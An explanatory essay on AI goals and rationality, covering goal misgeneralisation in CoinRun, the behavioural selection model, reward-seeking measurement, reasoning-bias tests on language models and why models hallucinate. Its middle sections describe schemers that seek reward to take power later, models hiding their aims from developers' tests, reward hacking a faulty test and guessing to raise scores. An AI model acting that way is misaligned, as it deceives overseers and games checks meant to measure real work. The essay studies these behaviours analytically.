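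This makes it more likely that models will care about reward. Most people value pleasure at least somewhat, and some addicts value it a great deal. But people who love their children would usually refuse a pill that made them blissfully happy and indifferent to their children's fate, so valuing pleasure hasn't stopped them from valuing the things that came with it.

### The coin at the end of the level

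*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on many such levels, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

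When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that moved or jumped right at random. They think the agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and obstacles. In one level it jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

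The agent might have learned to reach the end wall rather than to run right, since either goal would explain this behaviour. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. They also looked at the critic, a component that estimates future reward during training. Its estimates were highest next to the wall, and the presence of a coin there made no discernible difference. The critic helps adjust the agent during training but doesn't choose its moves, so these estimates aren't much evidence that the agent values the wall but acts against that value, like someone who keeps eating when she knows she should stop.

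Whether the agent did well depends on the standard:

| Standard | Coin at the end | Coin moved |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward on the training levels | Close to the best possible | Not covered |
| The same reward, applied to the new levels | Succeeds | Fails, unless it hits the coin by accident |
| Likely learned goal: go right | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Intended goal: collect the coin | Succeeds | Fails, unless it hits the coin by accident |

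Here the developers rewarded exactly what they wanted, so the agent's failure is an example of goal misgeneralisation, unlike the birthday guess, which resulted from a badly chosen reward.

If the agent's goal is to go right, ignoring the coin is instrumentally rational. If its goal is to get the coin, ignoring it is an obvious mistake. If it has no goal, and has only learned which buttons to press in response to which pictures, its behaviour is arational. It would also be harsh to call what it learned unreasonable, since every training level fitted both goals equally well.

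More varied training removes much of the ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), training with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues instead used an algorithm that compared the old levels with new, unrewarded ones and produced two hypotheses about what the reward was for. The rewards the agent had already received did not show which was right, so a person looked at a picture illustrating each and made a single choice, picking the coin. After further training on that hypothesis, the agent collected 71.70% of the coins.

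An agent may also come to pursue as a goal something that was only a means to reward in training. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. Chests outnumbered keys by two to one in training, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

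### The behavioural selection model

The behavioural selection model, proposed in December 2025, is one way of thinking about which goal to expect an AI to end up with when many goals would do equally well in training. It treats an AI's behaviour as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what the AI does. One pattern might make the AI more likely to pick up rubbish when there is some nearby. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces leads training to strengthen it.

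Consider an AI that learns to write programs. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, which is a second model that rates the code. The causes and effects look roughly like this:

the AI's actions → tests passed and a good rating → reward → influence in deployment → later consequences

To predict whether a pattern will survive, we work out which actions it favours and then follow the arrows to see how much those actions increase its influence in deployment. A motivation, in this model, is a pattern that favours whatever it predicts will lead to a certain result. Three families of motivation can do as well as possible:

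- **Fitness-seekers** want influence in deployment for its own sake, or something that closely causes it, such as reward.
- **Schemers** want something that comes after it. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible in the long run would seek reward in training so that it could make paperclips later.
- **Kludges** are bundles of more limited motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, that together earn as much reward as a single-minded pursuit of reward would.

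Suppose there are ten tests and one is faulty, so that only a wrong answer passes it. An AI that wants to write correct code passes nine. A fitness-seeker passes all ten because this gets it more reward, a schemer because it wants to survive training, and a kludge because it likes passing tests. The reward favours all three over the intended goal and can't distinguish between them. (The section on guessing, flattering and cheating discusses such reward hacking.)

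The three may behave very differently after training. The schemer may try to take power once it can. The kludge may go on passing tests harmlessly, or do something nobody anticipated in a situation its motivations don't fit. Each could be acting rationally by its own standard, so we can infer little from their identical training scores about what would count as a mistake for each one.

*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that wanting reward is only one of several motivations in the first family. A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants the highest total reward for the current task. A return-on-the-action seeker cares only about what strengthens its present action, typically the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones discounted. Suppose one action earns 4 points now and another earns 6 points a step later, and the discount halves a reward's value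 with each step. The reward-on-the-episode seeker prefers the 6 points, while the return-on-the-action seeker prefers the 4 because it values the delayed 6 at only 3. An influence seeker would give up either reward if that made developers more likely to deploy it. If developers honestly offered an AI full control of its reward in a sealed test, a reward-on-the-episode seeker that believed them should accept, even if it expected them to scrap it afterwards, while an influence seeker should decline.

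Which motivation emerges from training depends on how likely the network was to learn it in the first place, as well as on how well it does in training. The behavioural selection model compares this to Bayesian updating, which combines prior probabilities with new evidence. A single goal that applies everywhere may be simpler for a network to represent than a collection of drives. Schemers have to work out that reward serves their later plans, and this reasoning might weaken if it never makes a difference in training. But there are far more long-term goals that would lead to scheming than there are kinds of fitness-seeking. Critics reply that we can't conclude anything from the number of possible goals unless we know how likely a network is to learn each one.

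Developers also test models and change the training if they dislike what they see. This penalises an AI that openly pursues reward, but it can favour one that hides its aims. Chance also matters, because a model penalised early on for a crude form of cheating may never try the subtler form that would have earned more reward.

Other critics doubt that reward is the main influence on what current models want. Developers also train models on written descriptions of the character they should have, and pretraining still strongly influences models after reinforcement learning. A defender of the selection model can treat this training as another kind of selection, but the prediction then depends on the details. In a clarification in May 2026, the selection model's author said that it leaves out how an AI might change its motivations by reflecting on them, and that this could matter most. The author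 also compared future AIs with people, whose motivations are shaped heavily by culture as well as by natural selection.

The behavioural selection model is also difficult to apply to questions about rationality, because in this model "motivation" is only a way of describing and predicting behaviour. An AI can have the motivation that an opening bracket should have a closing one, and, as with utility functions, any behaviour fits some set of such motivations.

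### Does reinforcement learning give a system goals?

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that reinforcement learning can give a system goals but that supervised learning, which supplies the correct output for every input, can't. An image classifier can't learn to give a label for the sake of what follows, because its label for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, whereas each move in a video game changes what the player faces next.

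Suppose opening a door earns no points but leads to a room where the system expects to earn 10. A common algorithm adds the points the system gets immediately to a discounted estimate of what comes next, then subtracts the system's current estimate of the value of opening the door. If the current estimate is 0 and the discount factor is 0.9, the difference is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate rises. The system learns to open the door because of what that leads to. According to Butlin, a system is an agent, and has goals, if it learned to respond as it does through a process that was sensitive to such connections between actions and what they lead to.

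On this view a purely pretrained language model isn't an agent, because its predictions in training don't affect the text it sees next. A system trained by supervised learning to copy every move of a skilled game-playing agent wouldn't be an agent either, even if the two behaved identically. This is like the case of the two encyclopedia models, where a difference in history seemed too slight to decide which of them had beliefs. Butlin has a better answer here, since the two game players at least learned in different ways.

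Butlin's account explains an agent's actions by their contribution to reward. In CoinRun, this seems to make collecting coins the agent's goal, so that running past one would be a failure by the agent's own standard. But Butlin uses "norm" broadly, for any non-arbitrary standard of better or worse performance, and doesn't claim that the agent has the goal in mind. Failing to meet such a standard may justify saying that the agent performed badly, but it is less clear that it justifies calling the agent irrational when nothing that now guides its moves favours the coin.

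In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) thinks agency comes in degrees along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world directly, planning, and acting for reasons. For minimal goal-directedness, he relies on Dennett's intentional stance. On that view, the CoinRun agent's goal is to go right, because that is the goal that predicts what it does when the coin is moved.

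A higher degree requires the system to represent how valuable outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and to choose accordingly. Dung contrasts this with habitual control, in which a system has learned which actions tend to work in which situations but doesn't represent the outcomes it is pursuing. The CoinRun agent learned by a method that doesn't require it to represent outcomes, so it may well have only habits.

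Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons. Dung replies that searching ahead shows only the higher degree of goal-directedness. He thinks acting for reasons also requires beliefs, and perhaps the ability to think about one's reasons and accept or reject them. We don't need to settle this to say that a system chose a poor means to its goal. If a planner represents the coin as the best outcome and has found a route to it, but goes elsewhere, it has failed by its own standard, whether or not it can reflect on its reasons.

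### How could we tell what a model is after?

Good performance in training doesn't show which goal a system has learned, so researchers have to find situations in which different goals lead to different behaviour. Moving the coin tested whether the agent was pursuing coins or the end of the level, and letting it through the wall tested whether it was pursuing the wall or just going right. A failure in a new situation might also mean that the system has stopped pursuing anything. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare the probability of the system's path if it were pursuing some goal with the probability if it were following a fixed rule. In a small grid world, a system that walked to where the target used to be had a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, while one that had memorised a route and moved randomly elsewhere had a probability of about 7%. This method requires a list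 of possible goals and their prior probabilities, which nobody has for a chatbot.

Asking a language model about its goals doesn't settle whether the training objective is one of them. When researchers inferred from a model's choices which consideration had mattered most, the model's own explanation only partly matched their inference. Even a model that writes "to get a high reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a phrase from its pretraining, or seeking reward as a means to some other goal.

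A more promising approach is to change what a model believes and see whether its behaviour changes too. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents describing what a grader rewards, which conflicted with what users or developers wanted. They used training rather than a prompt because a model that notices the set-up may behave differently.

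The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports results for versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different points in reinforcement learning. These versions often sided with the grader on coding and alignment tasks, and tended to do so more as training continued. The researchers also tested an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after training it to exploit flaws in its reward. Its average shift towards the grader's preferences rose from 33% to 86%.

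The models' behaviour changed with their beliefs about the grader, which a fixed set of habits wouldn't do. This is evidence that the models had come to aim, to some extent, at what they thought would score well. It doesn't show that they wanted reward for its own sake. A model scheming towards some other goal would also side with the grader, and a model might care about the grader's approval without caring about the number that training uses. A reader commenting on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* also wondered whether the method works only because developers don't yet use it in training, so models haven't learned to distrust the documents it relies on.

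If a chatbot aimed at the grader's approval, and believed that the grader gave points for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know", then guessing 3 July would be a suitable means to its goal. A chatbot that aimed to follow its user's instructions would be making a mistake by its own standard if it guessed the same date, even if both chatbots had learned to guess from the same rewards.

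## When a model fails a reasoning test, has it broken a norm or learned its data well?

We can check a model's answers against the rules of logic and probability even when nobody knows what the model is aiming at. Psychologists have given people such tests since the 1960s, and have argued for almost as long about whether a wrong answer shows that someone is irrational. Researchers now give many of the same tests to language models, so the argument about people is useful here too.

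### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 142 students about a fictional woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

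That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 20 out of 1,000 women like Linda work as bank tellers, at most 20 of them are feminist bank tellers. The general rule is P(A and B) ≤ P(B), which psychologists call the conjunction rule.

The rule is a coherence norm, so an experimenter can mark the answers without knowing how likely a woman like Linda is to work in a bank. The experimenter only needs a case where the rule and people's first impressions disagree. Tversky and Kahneman wrote the description to fit a feminist and not a bank teller, so adding feminism to the second statement makes it sound more like Linda while making it less probable.

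They concluded that people were judging how well each statement fitted the description instead of how probable it was. Even people who know better feel strongly drawn to the wrong answer. *Rethinking Rationality* (Pothos and Pleskac, 2022) quotes the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who knew the right answer but felt that a little homunculus in his head kept shouting "but she can't be just a bank teller".

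### Did the students make a mistake?

The students' errors don't look like momentary slips by people who knew the rule. Slips ought to be random, but most of the students went wrong in the same direction, and students who do badly on one reasoning test of this sort also tend to do badly on others. When Tversky and Kahneman interviewed people afterwards, most had noticed that one statement included the other but hadn't seen that this determined the answer. One interviewee accepted the rule and said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

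The students may instead have answered a different question. Someone who sees the two statements side by side may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. On that reading, choosing the other statement breaks no rule. To rule this out, Tversky and Kahneman told a new group that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. "Probable" can also mean something like "believable" in everyday speech, so they asked another group which statement they would bet on to win $10, and 56% chose the feminist bank teller.

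Misunderstanding may therefore explain a good part of the original 85%, but it explains much less of Tversky and Kahneman's results with doctors. The doctors ranked symptoms by how likely a patient, such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung, was to have them. On average, 91% ranked an unlikely symptom together with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. The instructions said that a patient could have several symptoms, and 60 of the 62 doctors asked about this afterwards said they had understood it.

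The experimenter may also be applying the wrong norm. In a test by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants choose which cards they must turn over to check the rule that every card with an A has a 3 on the back. The logical answer is A and 7, because only an A without a 3 can break the rule. Most people choose A and 3, or only A.

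The usual answer to Wason's puzzle is wrong by the rules of logic. But according to Pothos and Pleskac, later work showed that it is reasonable by the rules of probability if people are trying to reduce their uncertainty rather than looking for a counterexample. Suppose you want to know whether a rare mushroom makes people ill. You would talk to people who had eaten it and people who were ill, but not to millions of healthy people, even though one of them might be the counterexample.

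In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, first published in 1981, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (2008) points out that the students who fail reasoning tests go on to run the institutions of modern civilisation. He holds that our rules of good reasoning ultimately rest on people's own intuitions about it. If so, experiments can reveal lapses and illusions but not a fault in people's basic competence. Stein, in *Without Good Reason*, replies that whether people are rational is an empirical question that analysing concepts can't settle.

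I think Cohen's view has trouble with what happened when Tversky and Kahneman showed a group of doctors their mistakes.

The subjects didn't defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. They apparently already accepted the rule and felt they had failed to follow it. Their defenders also tend to question a rule only when most people break it.

One way to judge whether a rule is the right standard is to see who follows it. In a group of 150 students, the 121 who got the Linda problem wrong had scored on average 82 points lower in the SAT, an American university entrance test, than the 29 who got it right, which suggests that the conjunction rule is the right standard. But the same method can also support the critics. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it catches every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. By the usual calculation,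 someone who tests positive has just under a 2% chance of having the disease. Yet students who answered over 90% had higher average scores than those who answered under 10%.

### Giving the tests to language models

Hahn (2026) says in *Human Rationality in Research* that whether AI systems really reason is largely a conceptual question, but whether their behaviour fits the rules of rationality is wholly empirical. That is right but incomplete. As with people, we can't conclude much from a score until we know how the system interpreted the question and whether the experimenter chose the right rule.

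Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz published one of the first studies of how language models reason in 2023, using GPT-3, a model from 2020. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) lists the Linda fallacy among the errors Binz and Schulz found. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested seven models in 2024. The models often gave wrong answers that differed from the usual human ones, and often changed their answers when asked the same question again.

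The original students had never heard of Linda, but a language model has probably read about her many times. It might give the right answer because it remembers the textbook explanation, or the wrong one because it remembers what most people say. Neither would show how it reasons about a new case. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* mentions an experiment that replaced the trigger words in a modified Linda problem with meaningless codes, after which models broke the conjunction rule less often. The models may have been reacting to a familiar puzzle, though people would presumably also do better if the description no longer reminded them of a feminist.

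Researchers can avoid famous examples by writing new ones. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested inferences about obligation and permission in three versions. One agreed with common sense, one contradicted it, and one used made-up words, as in "It is not obligatory to flibbertigibbet". The believability of the content affected the models' judgement of the logic, as it does people's. People are usually thought to reason more easily about what someone must do than about what must be true, but the models were not consistently better at either.

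On some of these inferences, a model can also be marked wrong for a sensible answer. In the standard logic of obligation, "You must post the letter" implies "You must post the letter or burn it". A model that rejects this step breaks the textbook rule, but its answer matches most people's intuitions.

### What newer tests found

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight biases, collecting over 2.8 million answers. The models' answers fitted the bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of instances. Models with more than 32 billion parameters were less biased in only 39.5% of cases. More detailed prompts reduced most biases by up to 14.9% but increased one, overattribution, by up to 8.8%.

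If these biases are like hasty human judgements, models should do better when they think for longer. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with seven models, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Each of 30 management decisions came in two versions that differed only in something irrelevant, such as a number mentioned beforehand or whether the wording emphasised gains or losses. The models answered by choosing a point on a scale. They answered each version ten times, which helps separate a consistent bias from random variation.

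The bias score is the difference between the two average answers, divided by the length of the scale. If an irrelevant number moves the average answer from 5 to 7 on an 11-point scale, the score is 2/10 = 0.2. The score is positive if the answer moves in the direction typical of people, and negative if it moves the other way.

More thinking did not reliably reduce the size of the bias in any model. The irrelevant change moved GPT-5.1's answers by an average of 24% of the scale with thinking off and 30% with it on, though the difference could easily be due to chance. But some of the models used few thinking tokens. GPT-5.1 used only about 117 however high Kraishan set the limit, and Claude averaged about 600 at most. DeepSeek-R1 used around 1,600, and its bias did not reliably fall either.

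More surprisingly, only one of the six biases, anchoring, clearly ran in the same direction as in humans. Four others leaned the opposite way in all seven models, but with only five decisions for each bias, this reversal was statistically reliable only for framing, the effect of describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss. Perhaps the models overcorrected because the problems resembled familiar tricks, but that is a guess.

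A bias in the unusual direction is no more rational than one in the human direction. The two versions contain the same relevant information, so a consistent reasoner should give both the same answer. But an anchor is sometimes evidence, since a colleague who mentions a figure before asking for your estimate may know something. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* addresses this by presenting the same number as either the output of a random generator or a figure from a reliable source. A model that moves its estimate towards the number may be reasoning well if the source is reliable, but not if the number is random.

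Other studies have had mixed results on whether better models are less prone to anchoring. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* cites two that found less anchoring in reasoning models, and one in which stronger GPT models remained anchored even when told to ignore the anchor number. Kraishan found that asking a model to restate the numbers in the question before answering lowered anchoring on all five decisions, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

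There is also some evidence that the same questions are hard for people and models. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared human answers to everyday reasoning questions with those of 42 open-weight models. For each standard deviation increase in a model's preference for the right answer, people's accuracy on that question was about five percentage points higher. This hardly changed after allowing for how common the word sequences were. The result suggests that some of the models' errors resemble human ones, though shared difficulty doesn't prove a shared cause.

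### Why good prediction can require a false answer

A language model may give a wrong answer because it has learned to predict text extremely well, though so far we have treated wrong answers as failures of some kind.

Suppose that in the training text, 70% of passages that begin "For a man of his time, Napoleon was" continue with "short", which is a myth, and 30% continue with "average", which is true. Nothing earlier in the passages helps to tell them apart. If a model gives "short" a probability of q and "average" the rest, its average loss is

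L(q) = −0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q).

| Probability given to "short" | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.11 |
| 30% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.76 |

If a myth completes a sentence 70% of the time in the training text, and a model gives it probability q, the model's expected loss is lowest where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7. In general, a model minimises its expected loss by matching the frequencies in the text. A model that gave the myth only 5% because it is false would have an average loss 1.5 nats higher (a nat is the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms), and training would push it back towards 70%.

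The 70% is only a prediction, and the system still has to turn it into an answer. It will repeat the myth seven times out of ten if it picks words at random according to their probabilities, and every time if it always picks the most probable word.

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans called answers of this kind imitative falsehoods. In 2021 they published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful, although they did better on similar trivia questions that involved no misconception. We would expect this pattern if the larger models had learned the misconceptions better. Part of the effect may come from the choice of questions,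 since the researchers discarded some that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right.

A model that predicts well won't always repeat the myth, however. Suppose the 70% of passages come from gossip websites and the 30% from scholarly biographies, and the model can tell which it is reading. It can then predict "short" on the websites and "average" in the biographies, with a loss close to zero. To do this, it has to learn both the myth and which sources repeat it. Whether it tells a user the truth then depends on what kind of text the user's question resembles and on how it learned to handle such questions in post-training.

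A good predictor should expect the wrong answer to the Linda problem when a passage reads like a student's answer sheet from the original experiment, and the right answer when it reads like the solutions page of a statistics textbook. A model that fails the test may therefore be accurately predicting what a student would write.

### Looking for mistakes that people don't make

Tests designed for people are good at finding human mistakes but may miss others. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) therefore started from the problem a language model is trained to solve, which is predicting the next word from the ones before it (autoregression). They adapted Anderson's rational analysis, which starts from a mind's goal, its environment and its computational limits. For a language model, these become the training task, the training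 text and the network's architecture.

From this they predicted that models would do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well the output explains the input, and the second measures how common the output is in general. In a simple cipher, only one message fits the code, so the first factor should be zero for every other message and the second shouldn't matter. But a network's estimates are never perfect, so the second factor can still affect its answer.

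McCoy and colleagues put the sentence "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons" into code, and GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". Some invented figures show how a model could make this mistake. Suppose the model sets the first factor at 0.9 for the correct sentence and 0.05 for the version with "changed", and that the version with "changed" is 100 times as common. The two products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 5, so the model gives the wrong version a probability of about 85%. If it read the code more accurately and set the first factor for the wrong version at 0.001, that probability would fall to 10%.

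McCoy and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on 11 tasks, and most of the results fitted their predictions. GPT-4 decoded messages in rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, with 51% accuracy when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it wasn't. Models also counted more accurately when the answer was a round number such as 30, which is more common in text than 29.

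The frequency of the task mattered too. People online use rot-13 to hide spoilers, so it is over 100 times as common as rot-12, which is no harder. GPT-4 was right at least half the time on the three most common shifts, 1, 3 and 13, and less than 3% of the time on every other shift. Given a message in rot-10 about a doctor of humanities who had founded a newspaper, it produced "To be or not to be". This also fits the Bayesian account, because when a model can hardly decode the message, the first factor barely distinguishes one candidate from another, and the model outputs the most common text.

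These results show that some tasks were harder for the models than others, but they don't show that the models couldn't do the harder ones. McCoy and colleagues mostly asked the models to answer straight away. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its accuracy on ciphers considerably, though the same patterns remained. The researchers also didn't give the tasks to people, who find unlikely sentences harder too, and they left the effects of post-training for later work.

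*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. How common a task was now mattered much less. o1 seemed equally good at sorting words into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but when every word began with the letter i, it did better at alphabetical order. It made acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), but used far more tokens.

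Both papers are about models that newer ones have overtaken, and a system that can run a program will decode any of these ciphers easily. So we can't infer from the percentages how well current models would do. The prediction about where errors will occur may remain valid for longer, because it depends on the training objective rather than on a particular model.

### Does the origin of an error excuse it?

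McCoy and colleagues compare these failures to human back pain. The basic mammalian body plan evolved for walking on four legs, which helps to explain why so many people have bad backs, but it doesn't make their backs healthy. Similarly, Tversky and Kahneman explained the students' answer to the Linda problem by a shortcut that often works, but the answer was still wrong.

Sometimes, though, the explanation shows that the model correctly answered a different question. A purely pretrained model that gives "short" a probability of 70% in a sentence about Napoleon is exactly right about how likely that word is to come next. It is wrong about Napoleon only if its prediction expresses a belief about him, which some philosophers deny.

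Learning its data well doesn't excuse a chatbot that tells a user Napoleon was short, because the user asked about Napoleon, not about what people write about him. Someone who had only ever heard the myth could reasonably believe it, but the chatbot's training text included biographies as well as gossip websites. A person who had read both, and could tell which were more careful, would be judging the evidence badly if she just went with the majority.

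GPT-4's cipher errors are different because they fail the user and don't serve the training objective either. When a coded message in the training text is followed by its solution, the solution is normally correct, so a model that could decode rot-12 would predict the text better. Limited capacity might partly excuse the errors. A network that can't learn everything will usually achieve a lower average loss by learning rot-13 instead of rot-12, so GPT-4's bad answers on rot-12 could come from a program that is close to bounded-optimal for the training objective.

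Writing "changed" instead of "chanted" is easier to defend than writing the line from *Hamlet*. If you can read only "ch", "n" and "ed" in a smudged note, the more common word is the better guess. Word frequency is a weaker guide if you know that the writer likes strange sentences, but GPT-4 saw each message separately and couldn't have learned that. The line from *Hamlet* had almost nothing to do with the coded message, and a reader who could make out so little should have said that she couldn't decode it.

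## Can it be rational for a model to guess, flatter or cheat?

Training may reward a model for guessing what a smudged note says instead of saying it can't read it. It may also reward agreeing with the user, or passing a test without doing the work. Each of these can be the best way to get a high score, but people object to all of them, which raises the question of whether the fault is in the model or in the reward.

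### Why good predictors make things up

Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining leads language models to produce plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, even if everything in the training text is true. A model could avoid them by always writing "I don't know", or by reciting only text it has seen. But either policy would make it bad at predicting new text, which is the objective of pretraining.

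Their proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Half the statements in the sorting test come from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do the sorting. If there are E possible errors, we say that the model accepts a statement when it gives it a probability above 1/E, and otherwise rejects it. If there are V valid statements, then

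writing error ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ.

The writing error is the probability that the model produces a false statement, and the sorting error is the share of the test it gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text they make up.

The factor of 2 appears because true text and random errors each make up half of the sorting test. Each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes any false statement it accepts with a probability above 1/E, more than twice as much. If the model instead rejects true statements that make up 10% of real text, those statements make up 5% of the test. A well-calibrated model still gives all the statements it rejects about 10% of its probability in total. Each true statement among them gets at most 1/E, so nearly all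 of that 10% goes to false statements.

A model that gets 10% of the sorting test wrong will therefore write falsehoods at least about 20% of the time, provided V/E and δ are small. For birthdays V/E is small, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right date. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model that gave the accepted statements too much probability overall could reduce its loss by scaling down their probabilities.

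A model's expected error rate depends on the kind of fact. Models rarely get spelling or capital cities wrong, because spelling follows patterns and the training text names capitals many times. Birthdays, however, follow no pattern. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. A method devised by Alan Turing puts the chance that the next mention will be of somebody new at about 200/1,000, or 20%. A well-calibrated model writes birthdays for people it has never read about as often as real text does, and gets nearly all of them wrong. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a base model, which has had no training beyond pretraining, should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

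That figure is approximate. The full theorem subtracts δ, 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples, and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. For a perfectly calibrated model, these terms lower the 20% to about 18% with 100 million examples and to about 8% with one million. Rarity doesn't explain every error. In a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that models often invent references to publications, even though the training text usually mentions a publication several times. They suggest that a neural network is simply worse than a database at storing titles.

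A base model can make up a birthday without being overconfident. If it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, its uncertainty is exactly right. It produces a false date only because it has to write something and picks one.

### Does every model have to hallucinate?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that any language model will inevitably hallucinate, however its developers train it. They imagine numbered lists of all possible models and all possible questions. They then define the truth so that the first model is wrong about the first question, the second model about the second, and so on, which leaves every model wrong about at least one question.

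Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. A program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The proof from the two lists doesn't refute this, because it counts any output other than the right answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". It shows that no model can answer every question correctly, but not that every model must state falsehoods.

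Both groups agree that the usual ways of marking answers encourage guessing, and this is something developers can change.

### When does a guess pay?

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, and it does reduce hallucinations. But developers choose models and training methods partly by their scores on well-known tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten such tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know".

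Suppose a model is 30% confident of an answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess has an expected score of 0.3 and "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the expected score of a guess is 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, and the model should say "I don't know".

In general, if the model's confidence is p and a wrong answer costs L points, a guess has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L. This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants answers only when confidence is above some threshold t should therefore set L/(1 + L) = t, which gives a penalty of

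L = t/(1 − t).

| Confidence | No penalty (t = 0) | Lose 1 point (t = 50%) | Lose 3 points (t = 75%) | Lose 9 points (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Some tests of AI models have begun to penalise wrong answers. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 gives a "net score", which subtracts a point for each one. Kalai and colleagues think this is better than no penalty, but that no single penalty suits every purpose, since a mistake about how many people a lift can carry is worse than a mistake about an acronym. They propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess freely in a quiz and hold back when a mistake would be serious.

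They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and says it doesn't know if the answers disagree. When the question didn't mention marking, this check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the check raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30.

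At the higher penalties, where a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four models had negative average scores without the check. (The prompt expressed the penalty as an equivalent reward for not answering.) Each model would have done better replying "I don't know" to every question. The marking scheme doesn't explain this, because it penalised bad guesses and the models were shown it. They either overestimated their chances of being right or failed to act on their doubts.

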